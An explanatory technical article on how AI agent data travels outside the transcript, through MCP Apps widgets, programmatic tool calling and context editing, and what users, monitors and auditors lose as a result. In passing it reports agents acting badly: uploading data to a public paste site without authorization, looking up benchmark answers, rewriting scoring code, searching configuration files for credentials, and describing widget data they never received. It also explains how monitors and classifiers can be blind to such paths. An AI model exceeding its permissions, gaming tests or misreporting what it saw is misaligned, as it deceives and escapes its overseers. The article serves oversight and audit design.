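# Agent data paths that bypass the transcript, and what oversight loses

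## What an agent's transcript records and who relies on it

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it take actions such as reading files, running commands, querying a company's database and sending messages. The software logs each run in a transcript, which records the messages, tool calls and tool results in order, along with the model's reasoning where the provider keeps it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, defines a transcript as "the complete record of a trial", where a trial is one attempt at a task.

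An agent's transcript is often incomplete. Many agent systems now send data to users, programs and other computers by off-transcript paths, which are routes that leave little or no trace in the transcript. Engineers built most of these paths for good reasons, and a system can have several even if no one meant to hide anything. But the people who debug, supervise and audit agents work mainly from the transcript, and what they lose depends on which path the data took and what they needed the record for.

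### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or look up the weather by itself, so the software around it, called the harness or scaffold, does those things on request, in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents differ in detail, but the steps are much the same.

1. The harness builds the context, meaning the text and images that the model receives at this step. In Codex the context holds general instructions, a list of available tools, notes on file permissions and the working directory, the conversation so far and the user's latest message.
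2. The model produces either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs. A call to Codex's shell tool might contain the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file.
3. The harness picks the call out of the model's text and runs it. A tool, as the software developer Simon Willison explains, is a function that the harness makes available to the model. Some tools run on the user's machine. Others sit on a separate tool server, which the harness may reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which AI applications connect to tools and data.
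4. The harness adds the call and its result to the history, under a shared identifier, and sends the longer history back to the model.
5. The loop goes round again until the model writes a message to the user in place of a tool call. One request from the user can set off hundreds of calls.

The harness can log only what passes through it, and even in this simple loop some things don't. OpenAI's server, rather than the Codex program on the user's machine, arranges the opening items of the prompt and supplies the system message, which carries more weight than any other instruction. The server returns the model's reasoning as a readable summary plus an encrypted block for it to decrypt later, so a log on the user's machine contains an item the user can't read. Codex sandboxes its own shell tool but not tools from MCP servers. The harness receives only an MCP server's reply to a call, not a record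 of what the server did while answering.

### Four things often taken for one

Reading a transcript as an account of what happened conflates four separate things: what the model received, what the log stores, what the user saw, and what happened in the world.

In a plain chatbot the first three are nearly the same, because the user's questions and the model's replies make up the prompt, the log and the screen. The user rarely sees the developer's standing instructions, and a very long chat may lose its oldest messages, but someone who reads the log afterwards knows almost everything that passed between the user and the model. The fourth hardly arises, because a chatbot only produces text.

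When agents began using tools, what the model read, what the user saw and what the log recorded began to differ. A tool result can run to thousands of lines, of which the model may need one and the user fifty, so developers began to send different parts to different places. A tool call can also change things outside the conversation, and the log does not record those changes.

The gap between what the model received and what the log stores is the easiest to overlook, because the stored history looks like what the model read. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context editing* describes a feature that deletes old tool results once a prompt passes a threshold, by default 100,000 tokens (word fragments). The server removes the oldest results first, replaces each with a placeholder, and by default keeps the three most recent tool uses. This happens before the prompt reaches the model,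 while the developer's application keeps the full history. An investigator who finds a policy document near the top of that history could conclude that the model ignored it, even though the model had only a placeholder when it made the decision. The server's response reports how many results it cleared, which helps teams that saved the response.

The saved record can also contain less than the model read. This happens when a team saves only the final history of a run that used compaction, in which a summary replaces the conversation so far and the agent continues from the summary. In Anthropic's worked example, compaction shrinks a history of nearly 100,000 tokens to two or three thousand. Codex also compacts long conversations, and part of what it keeps is another encrypted item. There is a smaller mismatch in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs user-defined scripts called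 hooks at set moments. According to Anthropic's release notes, when a hook's output exceeds 50K, the program saves the output to disk and gives the model a file path and a preview. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that an agent's inputs come from the task, the harness and the model's provider, so working out exactly what the agent saw "can be non-trivial".

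The user's screen can also show less or more than the log. Anthropic's documentation explains that Claude Code by default collapses calls to MCP servers into a single line such as "Called slack 3 times", so a user who wants the details has to open a transcript viewer. In other products, a tool server can supply a widget, an interactive panel inside the chat window, with data and buttons that are not in the log.

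An agent's log can record every word accurately without showing whether the task was done. In Anthropic's example, an airline agent may finish by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. An accurate log can also be far too coarse. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentSpy* that an agent's log records nothing smaller than a single action. If the agent runs a helper script that reads the user's private keys and uploads them, the log shows only the one command, not the files or the destination.

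### The four readers

The model is the first reader, and it uses earlier calls and results to choose its next step. It reads them from its context rather than the stored transcript, and within a run that context is most of the information it has. If a result has been removed from the context, the model works from the placeholder or summary left in its place. For agents with a memory tool, Anthropic's system reduces this loss by warning the model before clearing results, so that it can write down what it still needs.

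The user reads a tidied version of the transcript on screen, partly to follow the work and partly to decide whether to allow it. There is decent evidence that people are bad at deciding what to allow. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were working in a mock environment with nothing at stake, and Anthropic published the numbers to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check,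 so the true rate for careful users may well be higher. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that their attention depends a good deal on what the software shows them. Even so, a user's approval is weak evidence that they examined what they approved.

A monitor is a person, a rule or another model that checks the record during or soon after a run to flag or stop bad behaviour. Bühler and colleagues describe a case that monitors are meant to catch, which OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. An agent already had the correct data on the local machine but, without authorization, uploaded it to a public paste site to get a link that its browser tool could cite.

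Developers sometimes give monitors only part of the transcript on purpose. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews risky actions before they run and receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The engineers removed the agent's prose so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and they removed tool results because those may contain text planted by an attacker. When they left both in, the classifier did worse on a small test set of 52 real overreaching actions. But removing them means the classifier can't trace where the agent got its information. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the identifier in a query or made it up.

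An auditor reviews the transcript afterward to establish what happened and whether it was allowed. Much of the published experience with this comes from researchers who test agents. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a pass or fail mark discards the evidence of how an agent reached its result, and they collect cases that were discovered only because somebody read the logs: agents that looked up benchmark answers online, agents that rewrote the code that scored them, and agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the right amount. In their own study of an airline customer-service benchmark, faulty and ambiguous tasks had nearly halved the agents' measured rate of succeeding five times out of five. They also point out that different questions need different parts of the record. The steps of the loop may be enough to show whether an agent can do something impressive, but an auditor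 deciding whether it cheated also needs the full instructions and constraints.

Auditors seldom read everything. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends sampling runs, for instance those that hit errors, came close to a step limit, or succeeded in suspiciously few steps. Sampling this way works if the warning signs are in the log. A run whose only error occurred inside a widget or a helper script looks clean, so the auditor has no reason to pick it. Better review software does not solve this problem. *Transect* (2026), which presents a tool for analysing long agent runs, observes that what reviewers can inspect depends on the source records.

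The law will require record-keeping for some systems. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's briefing on proposed changes to the EU AI Act, lists record-keeping under Article 12 among the requirements that would start on a different date. The final text of those changes is now in force, and according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for high-risk systems under Annex III of the Act apply from 2 December 2027. Many ordinary office agents may fall outside that class, though their owners can still face questions from accountants or customers.

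### An invented example: the expense assistant

In an invented example, a company gives its finance staff an expense assistant inside a chat client. The chat client is the host, meaning the application that the user works in and that connects the model to tool servers. A staff member asks the assistant to prepare the month's 240 expense claims.

The model calls a tool on the company's expense server. It receives one summary line giving the number of claims ready for review. The server also supplies a widget that shows every row. The user edits three amounts in the widget and clicks Approve.

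The assistant also checks the receipts. The model writes a program that calls the receipt tool directly, and only the program's final output returns to the model. This is known as programmatic tool calling. The program reports 12 receipts that do not match their claims. It passes claims in foreign currencies to a helper script, which contacts an exchange-rate site.

### Why designers keep data out of the context

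The assistant's designers could defend each of those choices. Tokens cost money each time the harness resends the history, and they fill the context window, which *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) calls "the scarcest shared resource in any agent system". Looking up 240 receipts is faster when a program does it alone, because the agent doesn't have to wait for the model again and again. Keeping rows out of the context also protects privacy, because they never reach the model's provider. Some customers care enough about this that Codex, as Bolin explains, resends the whole conversation with every request so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it. Secrets such as passwords and access tokens are safer where the model cannot find them, as Anthropic learned when an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Finally, a receipt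 or web page can contain planted instructions, which a model cannot follow if it never reads them.

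## Finding what the screen shows and does without the model

The widget where the user edits and approves claims is the easiest of the expense assistant's off-transcript paths to find, because the tool server has to declare it in advance. It is also the path where the most can happen without the model. Whatever the user does there, the transcript may contain only the tool call that opened the widget and the summary line that came back.

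### The standard behind the widget

The shared standard for such panels is MCP Apps, an extension to MCP. Maintainers at OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the proposal with the developers of MCP-UI, an earlier community project, and the MCP project published it on 21 November 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The project lists the version of 26 January 2026 as stable and a further draft as in development.

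OpenAI's Apps SDK, a kit for building apps inside ChatGPT, also shaped the design, and ChatGPT now implements the standard. Alpic's *In ChatGPT/Codex merge, OpenAI combines Apps and plugins, all based on MCP*, a vendor blog post, reports that OpenAI merged ChatGPT apps into "plugins" in July 2026 and that existing apps kept working. Documentation about the Apps SDK, ChatGPT apps and plugin UI therefore describes much the same system under different names.

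The tool server supplies the tools and an HTML page for the widget. The host fetches that page and runs it in a sandboxed frame, where it cannot reach the host's page, cookies or storage. The widget exchanges messages with the host, which forwards the widget's tool calls to the server. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps*, a guide to the project's Python library, the server never sends or receives the interface messages between widget and host. The server's log can show a tool call that came from a button, but not what the widget wrote into the model's context.

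An inventory of widgets starts with the server's tool list. Each tool that opens a widget has the address of the widget's page in its metadata, under `_meta.ui.resourceUri`. The server's separate list of pages is less reliable, because *SEP-1865*, the specification of MCP Apps (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025), allows servers to leave widget pages out of it. The specification also allows a server to register different tools for a host that cannot show widgets. An auditor using a test client that doesn't announce widget support may therefore find a text-only tool and conclude there is no widget, so the test client should announce the same capabilities as the host that staff use.

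### One tool result, three fields

When a tool finishes, the server returns a single result, and three of its fields determine what the model and the widget each receive. Salomon and colleagues illustrate these fields with a weather tool. The `content` field holds a sentence saying it is sunny and 72°F. The `structuredContent` field holds the same facts as typed data, plus a humidity reading of 45 that the sentence omits. The `_meta` field holds a timestamp and the name of the data source. The host passes all three to the widget, but under the specification only `content` enters the model's context. The user could therefore see a humidity figure that the model never received.

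The specification presents that division as a set of best practices, without the capitalised MUST that marks its binding rules, and hosts handle it differently. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Reference*, `content` and `structuredContent` both go to the model and appear in the conversation transcript, while `_meta` goes only to the widget.

Olivier Chafik and Anton Pidkuiko, two Anthropic engineers who also helped write the specification, gave a third account in a 2026 conference talk. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's write-up, *Anthropic's Lessons from Building MCP Apps*, the model may or may not see `structuredContent`, and does not see it when `content` is present. The specification requires every tool to return a meaningful `content` field, so the engineers' rule and the specification's have the same effect for any server that follows the standard, but ChatGPT's rule is different.

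| Field | Widget | Model, under the specification | Model, in the engineers' account | Model and transcript, in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `content` | Receives it | Receives it | Receives it | Both receive it |
| `structuredContent` | Receives it | Does not receive it | Does not receive it when `content` is present | Both receive it |
| `_meta` | Receives it | Does not receive it | Never receives it | Neither receives it |

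The user sees only what the widget draws from these fields, which may be all of them or very little.

Developers' experience supports OpenAI's account that ChatGPT's model reads both `content` and `structuredContent`. In a forum thread, *Control message after app tool call*, developers had put the sentence they wanted into `content`, but the model still summarised everything in `structuredContent`. The engineers' rule fits the specification, and presumably Claude, but anyone who relies on it in ChatGPT will expose data they meant to keep out of the model's context.

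A developer who posted a *Bug Report* on the same forum found that ChatGPT removed the `_meta` field before the widget received it, while Claude forwarded it. OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* records that in May 2026 ChatGPT began preserving the hidden `_meta` when it launches a widget. This probably fixed the problem, but the changelog entry concerns OpenAI's own interface, and the developer was reading the field through the standard one.

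Suppose the expense server puts its 240 rows in `structuredContent`. A host that follows the specification keeps the rows out of the context, but ChatGPT puts all 240 into both the context and the transcript. Moving them to `_meta` keeps them from ChatGPT's model, but they still pass through ChatGPT on the way to the screen, so this doesn't keep them from OpenAI altogether. An auditor needs to know which field carried the data, which host received it and roughly when, since the behaviour has changed within a year.

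### What a widget can do by itself

Once a widget is open, it can call tools. By default, both the model and the widget may call any tool, but a server can restrict a tool to the widget by setting its visibility to `["app"]`. The host must then leave that tool out of the list it gives the model. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* says the purpose is to keep refresh buttons, page controls and form submissions from cluttering the agent's context.

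Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Patterns*, a collection of recipes for developers, includes app-only tools that do more than refresh a page. One changes the quantity of an item in a shopping cart on the server. Another supplies a live dashboard that polls every two seconds, making 1,800 calls an hour that are not visible to the model. A third delivers a large file in 500 KB pieces to get around hosts' size limits and keep the data out of the model's context.

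App-only tools are easy to list because the server publishes them with all the others and the host hides them from the model. An auditor can take the server's list and remove every tool the model was offered, which leaves the tools reserved for the widget. But a button can also call an ordinary tool that the model could have called, and this method won't find those calls. The server receives an ordinary request in either case, according to the documentation for Model Context Protocol's Ruby library. The method will also miss tools that a widget declares itself without going through the server, a feature the Anthropic engineers expect in a later version of the standard.

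A widget can also bypass the tool server and fetch data directly from the internet. It may contact only the domains the server declares in a field called `connectDomains`, and the host must block all others. If the server declares none, the widget can't make any outside connections. The Anthropic engineers recommend direct fetches for data that needs no login and tool calls for data that does, because an access token passed in a tool result will have expired by the time someone reopens the chat three weeks later.

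The expense widget might fetch exchange rates this way. The host would know which sites the widget was allowed to contact, but the standard doesn't give the host a copy of what the widget sent or received. Salomon and colleagues correctly describe all communication between widget and host as auditable, but a direct fetch doesn't go through the host's message channel. The list of declared domains is therefore worth reading closely. So is `resourceDomains`, the companion list for images, scripts and fonts, because it accepts wildcards and an image request can carry data in its address.

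Widgets may also keep data between visits. The core standard does not cover this yet, so developers use their own workarounds. The official recipes suggest using the browser's local storage for small things, such as a PDF's current page, and app-only tools that save to the server for anything the user put effort into, such as annotations. ChatGPT has its own store, and OpenAI's *Add UI to your MCP server* shows how to divide the store's contents into `modelContent`, which the model should see, and `privateContent`, which it should not.

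The user's draft edits to expense claims could be stored in any of these places. If they are in local storage, the only copy is on the user's machine, where the host may clear it. Reopening the chat is not a reliable way to find out what the user saw, because the widget may load current data or restore a later state.

A click in the widget can also change data without involving the model. For any action on business data, OpenAI recommends that the widget call a tool, the server validate the request, update the data and return the new state, and the widget redraw itself. When the finance user clicks Approve, 240 claims change status in the company's database. In the specification's sequence of messages, the host returns the server's response to the widget, and no step adds it to the model's context. If someone asks a minute later whether the claims have gone through, the model has only the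 line saying that they are ready for review.

### What the host has to ask first

The specification doesn't require the host to ask the user before letting a widget do such things. Its binding rules require the host to sandbox the widget, block undeclared domains, and reject a widget's call to any tool reserved for the model. The language on user consent is weaker. The host may ask for consent before adding a widget's message to the chat, may put the widget's other requests through further approval, and should warn the user when a widget needs access to outside domains. In its launch announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026) likewise says that hosts "can require explicit approval" for tool calls that start in the interface. A host that silently forwards every click to the server complies with the standard, although Salomon and colleagues also expect it to log those calls.

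The permission prompts a user sees depend on settings. Since June 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to choose whether connected apps ask for permission always, before making changes, or only before important changes. Administrators of business workspaces set the defaults for their staff. OpenAI says the administrators' strictest option requires permission even before ChatGPT reads an app's data, while the loosest approves low-risk actions automatically. Two people using the same expense widget in different workspaces may therefore see different prompts, so an auditor who wants to know what a user agreed to needs the setting in force on that day. A builder should also press the widget's buttons under each setting, because a prompt that appears when the model calls a tool may not appear when a button calls it.

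### How the model learns about an edit

A widget can inform the model in two ways. It can use `ui/update-model-context` to send the host text or data for the model to read in future turns. It can also use `ui/message` to post a message in the chat, and the model normally replies.

A context update does not start a model turn. The host may hold it until the user's next message, and each update overwrites the one before, so if several arrive in the meantime, the host should deliver only the last. This suits widgets such as the PDF viewer the Anthropic engineers demonstrated, which sends a screenshot and page number whenever the reader turns a page. Someone can flip through 100 pages without using any tokens, and when they ask a question, the model receives the page they stopped on.

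The expense user's three edits are a harder case because the list of changes matters, not just the final amounts. Suppose the user cuts claim 31 from $84 to $48 and claim 112 from $190 to $19, and raises claim 207 from $60 to $66. The widget saves each edit on the server and sends a context update each time. The user then types, "Write my manager a note about what I changed." What the model can write depends on what the developer chose to include in each update.

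| Contents of each update | What the model receives with the user's message |
|---|---|
| The edit just made | Claim 207 only |
| Every edit since the widget opened, with old and new amounts | All three edits |
| The current amounts for all 240 claims | The three new amounts, with nothing to show that they changed |
| A running status, such as "3 edits saved" | None of the edits |

The second design is the safe one, but it is still easy to break. If the user clicks Approve before typing a message, and the widget then sends a last update saying "240 claims approved", that update replaces the list of edits and the model receives none of them. If the user changes claim 31 from $84 to $480 by mistake and then to $48, a widget that records one change per claim will omit the $480. And if the user approves the claims and closes the chat, the host may never deliver anything, because no next message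 arrives. The server can have all three edits even when the model and anyone relying on the transcript do not.

Under the first design, suppose the user asks a question after the second edit. The host delivers the update about claim 112, and the model answers with that update in its context. The update about claim 207 may then overwrite it, so the context at the end of the session no longer contains what the model relied on for its answer.

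A developer can avoid most of this by sending a `ui/message` after the user clicks Approve, listing each edit with its old and new amount. This uses a model turn. For longer material, the official recipes put most of it in a context update, then send a brief message that triggers the reply.

Messages have a drawback too, because the widget posts them in the user's role. A developer's report from June 2026, *Widget-originated ui/message now renders full message text in transcript (previously hidden)*, describes how ChatGPT used to hide such messages from the user, then began to show them on the web as if the user had written them. They stayed hidden in the Android and iPhone apps. An entry under the user's name may therefore be text that the user never typed and, on a phone, never saw. This matters for any monitor that treats the user's messages as evidence of what the user authorised, as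 the Claude Code classifier does. The host can identify which messages came from a widget and should mark them in its log.

Even the last update may not reach the model. In April 2026 a developer reported in *MCP App updateModelContext silently dropped for live-rendered iframes (works after page refresh)* that ChatGPT returned a success code for each update but never passed it to the model. The fault affected widgets opened during a live chat and went away when the user refreshed the page. The same code worked in another host.

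A second forum report of lost updates came from another developer, whose reading app lets the user select a phrase and ask about it. The first question or two after a reload usually worked. After that, the model might answer about an earlier selection or say that it could not see one. The app worked in Claude's web client. In ChatGPT, it worked much more reliably on Android than on the web or desktop. A third thread, *MCP App context updates not received in ChatGPT*, reports the same contrast with Claude, although someone in that thread suspected a limit on the size of tool results instead.

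These reports are forum posts, and OpenAI may have fixed the fault since. Someone replying to the second promised a quick fix if the developer could supply a server that reproduces the problem. The reports describe the same symptom, and the second developer explained why it is so hard to diagnose. The app can confirm that ChatGPT accepted an update, but it can't inspect what ChatGPT attached to the model's next request. A widget's log of successful updates therefore can't establish what information the model received.

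### When the model cannot see the screen

A model that lacks the data on the screen may describe it anyway. *ChatGPT Widget Implementation Guide*, a developer's notes on building a news-search widget, describes this problem. The developer had moved the articles into `_meta` so that the user would see headlines while the model received only a count. The model then described articles it had never received. The developer responded by adding a warning to the `content` field: "You CANNOT see the titles, sources, or content." The warning also forbids the model to claim otherwise and instructs it to direct the user to a button that adds an article to the conversation. The guide gives no figures for how often the model guessed or how well the warning worked, but the developer listed the problem among the common errors and put the warning on the checklist for every new tool.

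When the client cannot show a widget, that news tool gives the model the full text of the results. Two transcripts of the same search can therefore look very different, and only the one from the client without widgets contains what the user read.

Others tell the model not to comment. A developer in the forum thread about `structuredContent` found the description that the retailer Target had attached to its product widget. In it, Target tells the assistant to add no narrative or recommendations, because the interface "must serve as the single source of truth". The developer had never seen any commentary under that widget, although others in the thread had tried similar instructions without success. Omitting commentary prevents false remarks about the products, but it also leaves even less in the transcript about what the shopper saw.

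The Python guide warns against returning only a placeholder such as "[Rendered UI]", which is useless to both the model and a client without widgets. For the expense assistant, a good summary line would give the number of claims, their total and the time the data was read. It would also include a note that the user can edit amounts in the panel and that the model will not see the edits unless an update follows. If the user then asks about the new total, the model has some chance of answering that its figure may be out of date, whereas without the line it would very likely repeat the old total.

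OpenAI recommends using two tools instead, which happens to leave a better record. The first tool fetches the data and returns it to the model. The model filters or arranges the data, then calls the second tool, which only draws the widget from what the model supplies. In OpenAI's example, a property search cannot filter by school zone, so the model picks out the homes in the right zone and passes their identifiers to the drawing tool. The transcript then shows which homes the widget was asked to display. For 240 expense claims, this would give up the token savings and privacy that led the designers to use a widget. It makes more sense for a short list, or for the dozen claims whose receipts don't match. The record also covers only the opening screen, since whatever the user does afterwards still happens in the widget.

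### Approval dialogs

An approval is useful only to the extent that the action that follows matches the text the user read. In the expense assistant, the user might give approval in a dialog drawn by the host or with a button drawn by the widget.

Before running a tool that the model has requested, the host can show the user a dialog. Its wording depends partly on labels supplied by the tool server, which mark each tool as read-only or not, destructive or not, and able to reach the open internet or not. OpenAI states that these labels only influence how ChatGPT presents the call to the user, and that the server must enforce its own permissions. If a server wrongly labels a deletion as read-only, the user may see a mild prompt or, under a setting that allows reads automatically, perhaps none at all.

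OpenAI addresses this by reviewing plugins. Its developer documentation, *Plugins*, requires developers to justify each label when they submit a plugin and lists wrong labels as a common cause of rejection. Developers must also label any tool that sends data outside the current boundary as a write action, so that the host can ask for confirmation or run a preview. A company that connects its own internal server should not assume that anyone has checked the server's labels this way.

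All the text on the widget's Approve button comes from the tool server's HTML. According to OpenAI's security guidance, widgets in ChatGPT cannot use the browser's built-in confirmation box, so a developer who wants an "Are you sure?" prompt has to build one. The button's words and the call it sends are coded separately, and the standard includes no check that they match. Salomon and colleagues list misleading content among the remaining risks and propose that the host clearly mark where the widget begins and ends. Users can then tell whose words they are reading, but not whether those words are true.

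Most mismatches probably happen without bad intent. A user might filter the table to travel claims, see 30 rows and click "Approve all", and the button approves 240 claims. Or a colleague corrects a claim after the panel has loaded, and the user approves a figure that was never on the screen. The standard also lets a host pass the model's tool inputs to the widget while the model is still writing them, so that the widget can start drawing early. The host closes any open brackets so that the widget can read the fragment, but the last item may be cut short. A confirmation screen that drew its list from such a fragment could leave out the final claim. The specification forbids widgets from relying on these fragments for critical operations.

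Existing measures secure part of the approval process. Hosts can compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of the widget's HTML and allow only versions that somebody has reviewed, although the data the widget displays can still change. Since May 2026, when a tool call needs the user's approval, ChatGPT has withheld the call's inputs from the widget until the user approves it. This stops the widget from acting on the inputs early, but it also prevents the widget from helping the user check them beforehand, so the host's dialog has to show them properly.

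OpenAI's rules for purchases come closest to binding the text to the action. The server creates a checkout session with a unique identifier, line items and totals in whole cents. The widget displays the session, but the server relies on its own record and never on a total that only the widget calculated. The server must not charge twice if the same request arrives twice, and it returns a receipt at the end.

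The expense server could work the same way. It would create a batch with an identifier, a version number, a count and a total. The Approve button would send those four values, and the server would refuse if any claim in the batch had changed since that version. The colleague's late correction would then cause a refusal instead of going through unnoticed. The server's check would not catch the "Approve all" mistake, because a batch of 240 is still valid, but the count would give the user a chance to notice it.

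A faulty or malicious widget could display $48 when the batch total on the server is $480, and the version check would still pass. To prevent this, the host has to draw the final confirmation itself, using the values it is about to send. ChatGPT does something similar with its payment sheet, still in private beta, which the host supplies in place of the widget. For an ordinary tool call, the dialog will be useful only if the call contains something a person can recognise. A batch identifier alone would mean nothing to the user, so the call should also include the count and the total, even though the server could look them up. People will still miss things, as most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, but the host's log can at least record exactly which values were on the screen when the user clicked.

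## Finding what the surrounding software keeps from the model

The expense assistant's receipt check has no panel or buttons, so nobody would find it by looking at the screen. The checking program handles all 240 receipts and gives the model a list of 12. The harness also passes some data to tools without showing it to the model, and the harness or the provider may later remove things the model has already read. The missing data often still exists, but an auditor's access to it depends on whose software handled it and whether that software kept a copy.

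### Tool calls made by a program

Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* sets out the sequence for Claude, and a receipt check built this way would run as follows.

1. The developer makes the receipt tool callable from code by naming the code execution tool in a field called `allowed_callers`.
2. Claude writes a Python program that uses the receipt tool as a function. Anthropic runs the program in a container, a sealed-off environment on its own servers.
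3. When the program reaches a call to the receipt tool, it pauses. Anthropic's API, the interface between the developer's software and Claude, returns a `tool_use` block with the tool's name and inputs. The block's `caller` field identifies the program run that made the call. If Claude had made the call itself, the field would read `direct`.
4. The developer's software fetches the receipt and sends it back, together with the conversation so far and the paused container's identifier.
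5. The program resumes with the receipt as data, and pauses again whenever it needs another.
6. When the program ends, Claude receives its final output and carries on with the task.

The developer's software therefore handles every receipt and can log every one, possibly without extra work. In Anthropic's worked example, the developer adds each result to the message history as an ordinary `tool_result`, so a team that saves that history has all 240 receipts.

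This reverses the usual problem, because the log now holds more than the model read. Anthropic passed the 240 receipts only to the program, but someone who opens the history later will find them there and naturally assume that Claude read them. The `caller` field on the matching `tool_use` block shows that it didn't. If a log viewer or export script drops that field, the record becomes misleading even though no receipt is missing.

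Errors inside the program are also easy to overlook. If the developer's software takes more than about four minutes to return a result, the program gets a timeout error and Claude typically retries the call. In Anthropic's sample of such a failure, the return code is 0, which conventionally means success, and the error appears only in the separate error text. A reviewer who uses return codes to choose which runs to inspect would miss it. The slow call may also have finished after the program stopped waiting, so a retry could make the same change twice.

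OpenAI's version runs each JavaScript program on the company's servers in a fresh, isolated copy of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, according to *Programmatic Tool Calling*. The program has no direct network access, no general file system and no way to start other programs, so it can reach outside systems only through the tools in the request. The API returns separate items for the program's code, each call that the developer's software has to run, and the program's final output, with identifiers that link the calls to the program.

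As with Claude, the developer runs its own functions and can log what they return. How much ends up in the log by default depends on how the developer continues the conversation. If storage is off, the developer has to send back the full sequence of items each time, and so must have a complete copy. When storage is on, the developer can send only the new results and the previous response's identifier, and may then have only fragments on its own machines.

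### Tools that the provider hosts

A developer can log intermediate results when its own software produces them, but some tools run elsewhere. Programs on OpenAI's service can call OpenAI's hosted shell, its code interpreter and tools from MCP servers. When OpenAI's servers handle such a call, the developer's software doesn't supply the result, so the developer can log only what the response includes.

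OpenAI's guide describes the items for a developer's own functions in detail but doesn't specify whether the API response includes a hosted tool's result when a program made the call. To test this, a developer can write a program that calls a hosted tool whose result contains a known phrase and then discards the result. The developer can then search the raw response for the phrase. If it isn't there, OpenAI may still hold a copy of the result under whatever retention terms apply, and the owner of an MCP server can keep its own log.

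Anthropic doesn't let programs call tools that come through its MCP connector, or its tools for operating a computer or browser. A company that provides its receipt tool through that connector would first have to offer it to Claude as an ordinary function. LiteLLM's *Anthropic Programmatic Tool Calling* describes an earlier version of the feature, in which programs couldn't call web search either. They now can, and Anthropic reports that adding programmatic calling to basic search tools improved performance on web-research benchmarks by an average of 11%, with 24% fewer input tokens. Part of that saving comes from search results that the program read and discarded. Because web search runs on Anthropic's servers, the developer may have no copy of those results.

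Anthropic keeps container data for up to 30 days, and a request that includes the container's identifier restores the container during that time. An investigator who saved the identifier might recover files the program wrote. OpenAI's runtime keeps no JavaScript state between programs, so an investigator has nothing comparable to reopen.

### Code Mode and self-hosted agents

Cloudflare, which hosts web applications, offers a version called Code Mode with a built-in log. The model gets one tool that runs code, and the code reaches outside services through connectors. According to Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works*, the runtime intercepts every connector call and records its arguments and, by default, its result in a database that belongs to the application's agent.

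The runtime needs this log to resume a program after stopping it for a call that requires the user's approval. Once the user approves, it runs the code again from the beginning and supplies the recorded results instead of repeating the earlier calls. If a call on the second pass differs from the recorded one, the run ends with an error. Developers will therefore notice when the log breaks, which makes it more trustworthy than one kept only for auditors.

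The log still has gaps. If a connector marks a call `reexecute`, the runtime logs the arguments but not the result. Cloudflare intends this for reads that return large results and are easy to repeat, and looking up receipts fits that description. The runtime also deletes the oldest finished runs when there are more than 50, unless the developer raises the limit. If the developer allows the code direct network access, those requests bypass the connectors, and the log will show them only if the code wraps them in a recorded step.

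Code Mode can also hide the list of available tools. The model's instructions name the connectors but don't list every method, and the code searches for methods as it needs them. According to Cloudflare's *Code Mode*, the search results go into the running code. An auditor who wants to know what the model could have done therefore needs the connector configuration from the day of the run as well as the prompt.

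Other agents run the program on the user's own machine. Nous Research's *Code Execution (Programmatic Tool Calling)* describes this for Hermes, an agent that people can host themselves. The program sends each tool call to the main Hermes process, which runs it like an ordinary call, but the model receives only what the program prints. Whoever runs Hermes could log every tool result in the main process. But the program can also read files with plain Python, without a tool call, and finding those reads requires a record from the operating system. Variables can also persist between programs, so a program that makes no tool calls may use data that an earlier one loaded.

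| Arrangement | Who can log the intermediate results | What is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with tools the developer runs | The developer | The `caller` field, if the export drops it |
| OpenAI, with functions the developer runs | The developer | Older items, if the team relied on OpenAI's storage |
| Tools that the provider hosts | The provider, and the developer only if the response includes them | Results that the program discarded |
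| Code Mode | The application's owner, through the built-in log | Results of `reexecute` calls, and older runs |
| Hermes | Whoever hosts the agent | Files the program read without a tool |

A program's intermediate values go unrecorded unless the program writes them out, but an auditor who has the code and its inputs can usually recompute them.

### The receipts the model never read

The model reads 12 short lines instead of 240 receipts, which at 500 tokens each would come to 120,000 tokens. Savings on that scale depend on the task having a lot of data that the model doesn't need to read. On a benchmark that gave an agent 75 project-management tools, Anthropic found that programmatic calling cut billed input tokens by about 38% with no change in accuracy. On a customer-service benchmark where each turn needed only one or two calls, programmatic calling raised costs by about 8%.

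The 12 lines can't show whether the program's filter was right. Suppose 20 receipts don't match their claims. In five cases, the employee was charged in euros and entered the same number as dollars, which the program misses because it compares only the numbers. Three more receipts failed to load, and the program skipped them. The program prints the other 12, and the output is the same as if only those 12 were wrong.

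A software limit could cause the same problem on a larger scale. Nous Research limits each program to 50 tool calls by default, and further calls return an error. A program that requested 240 receipts and skipped the errors would check about a fifth of the claims and still print a plausible list. Hermes does report the number of tool calls made, so a reader who knew how many to expect could detect the problem.

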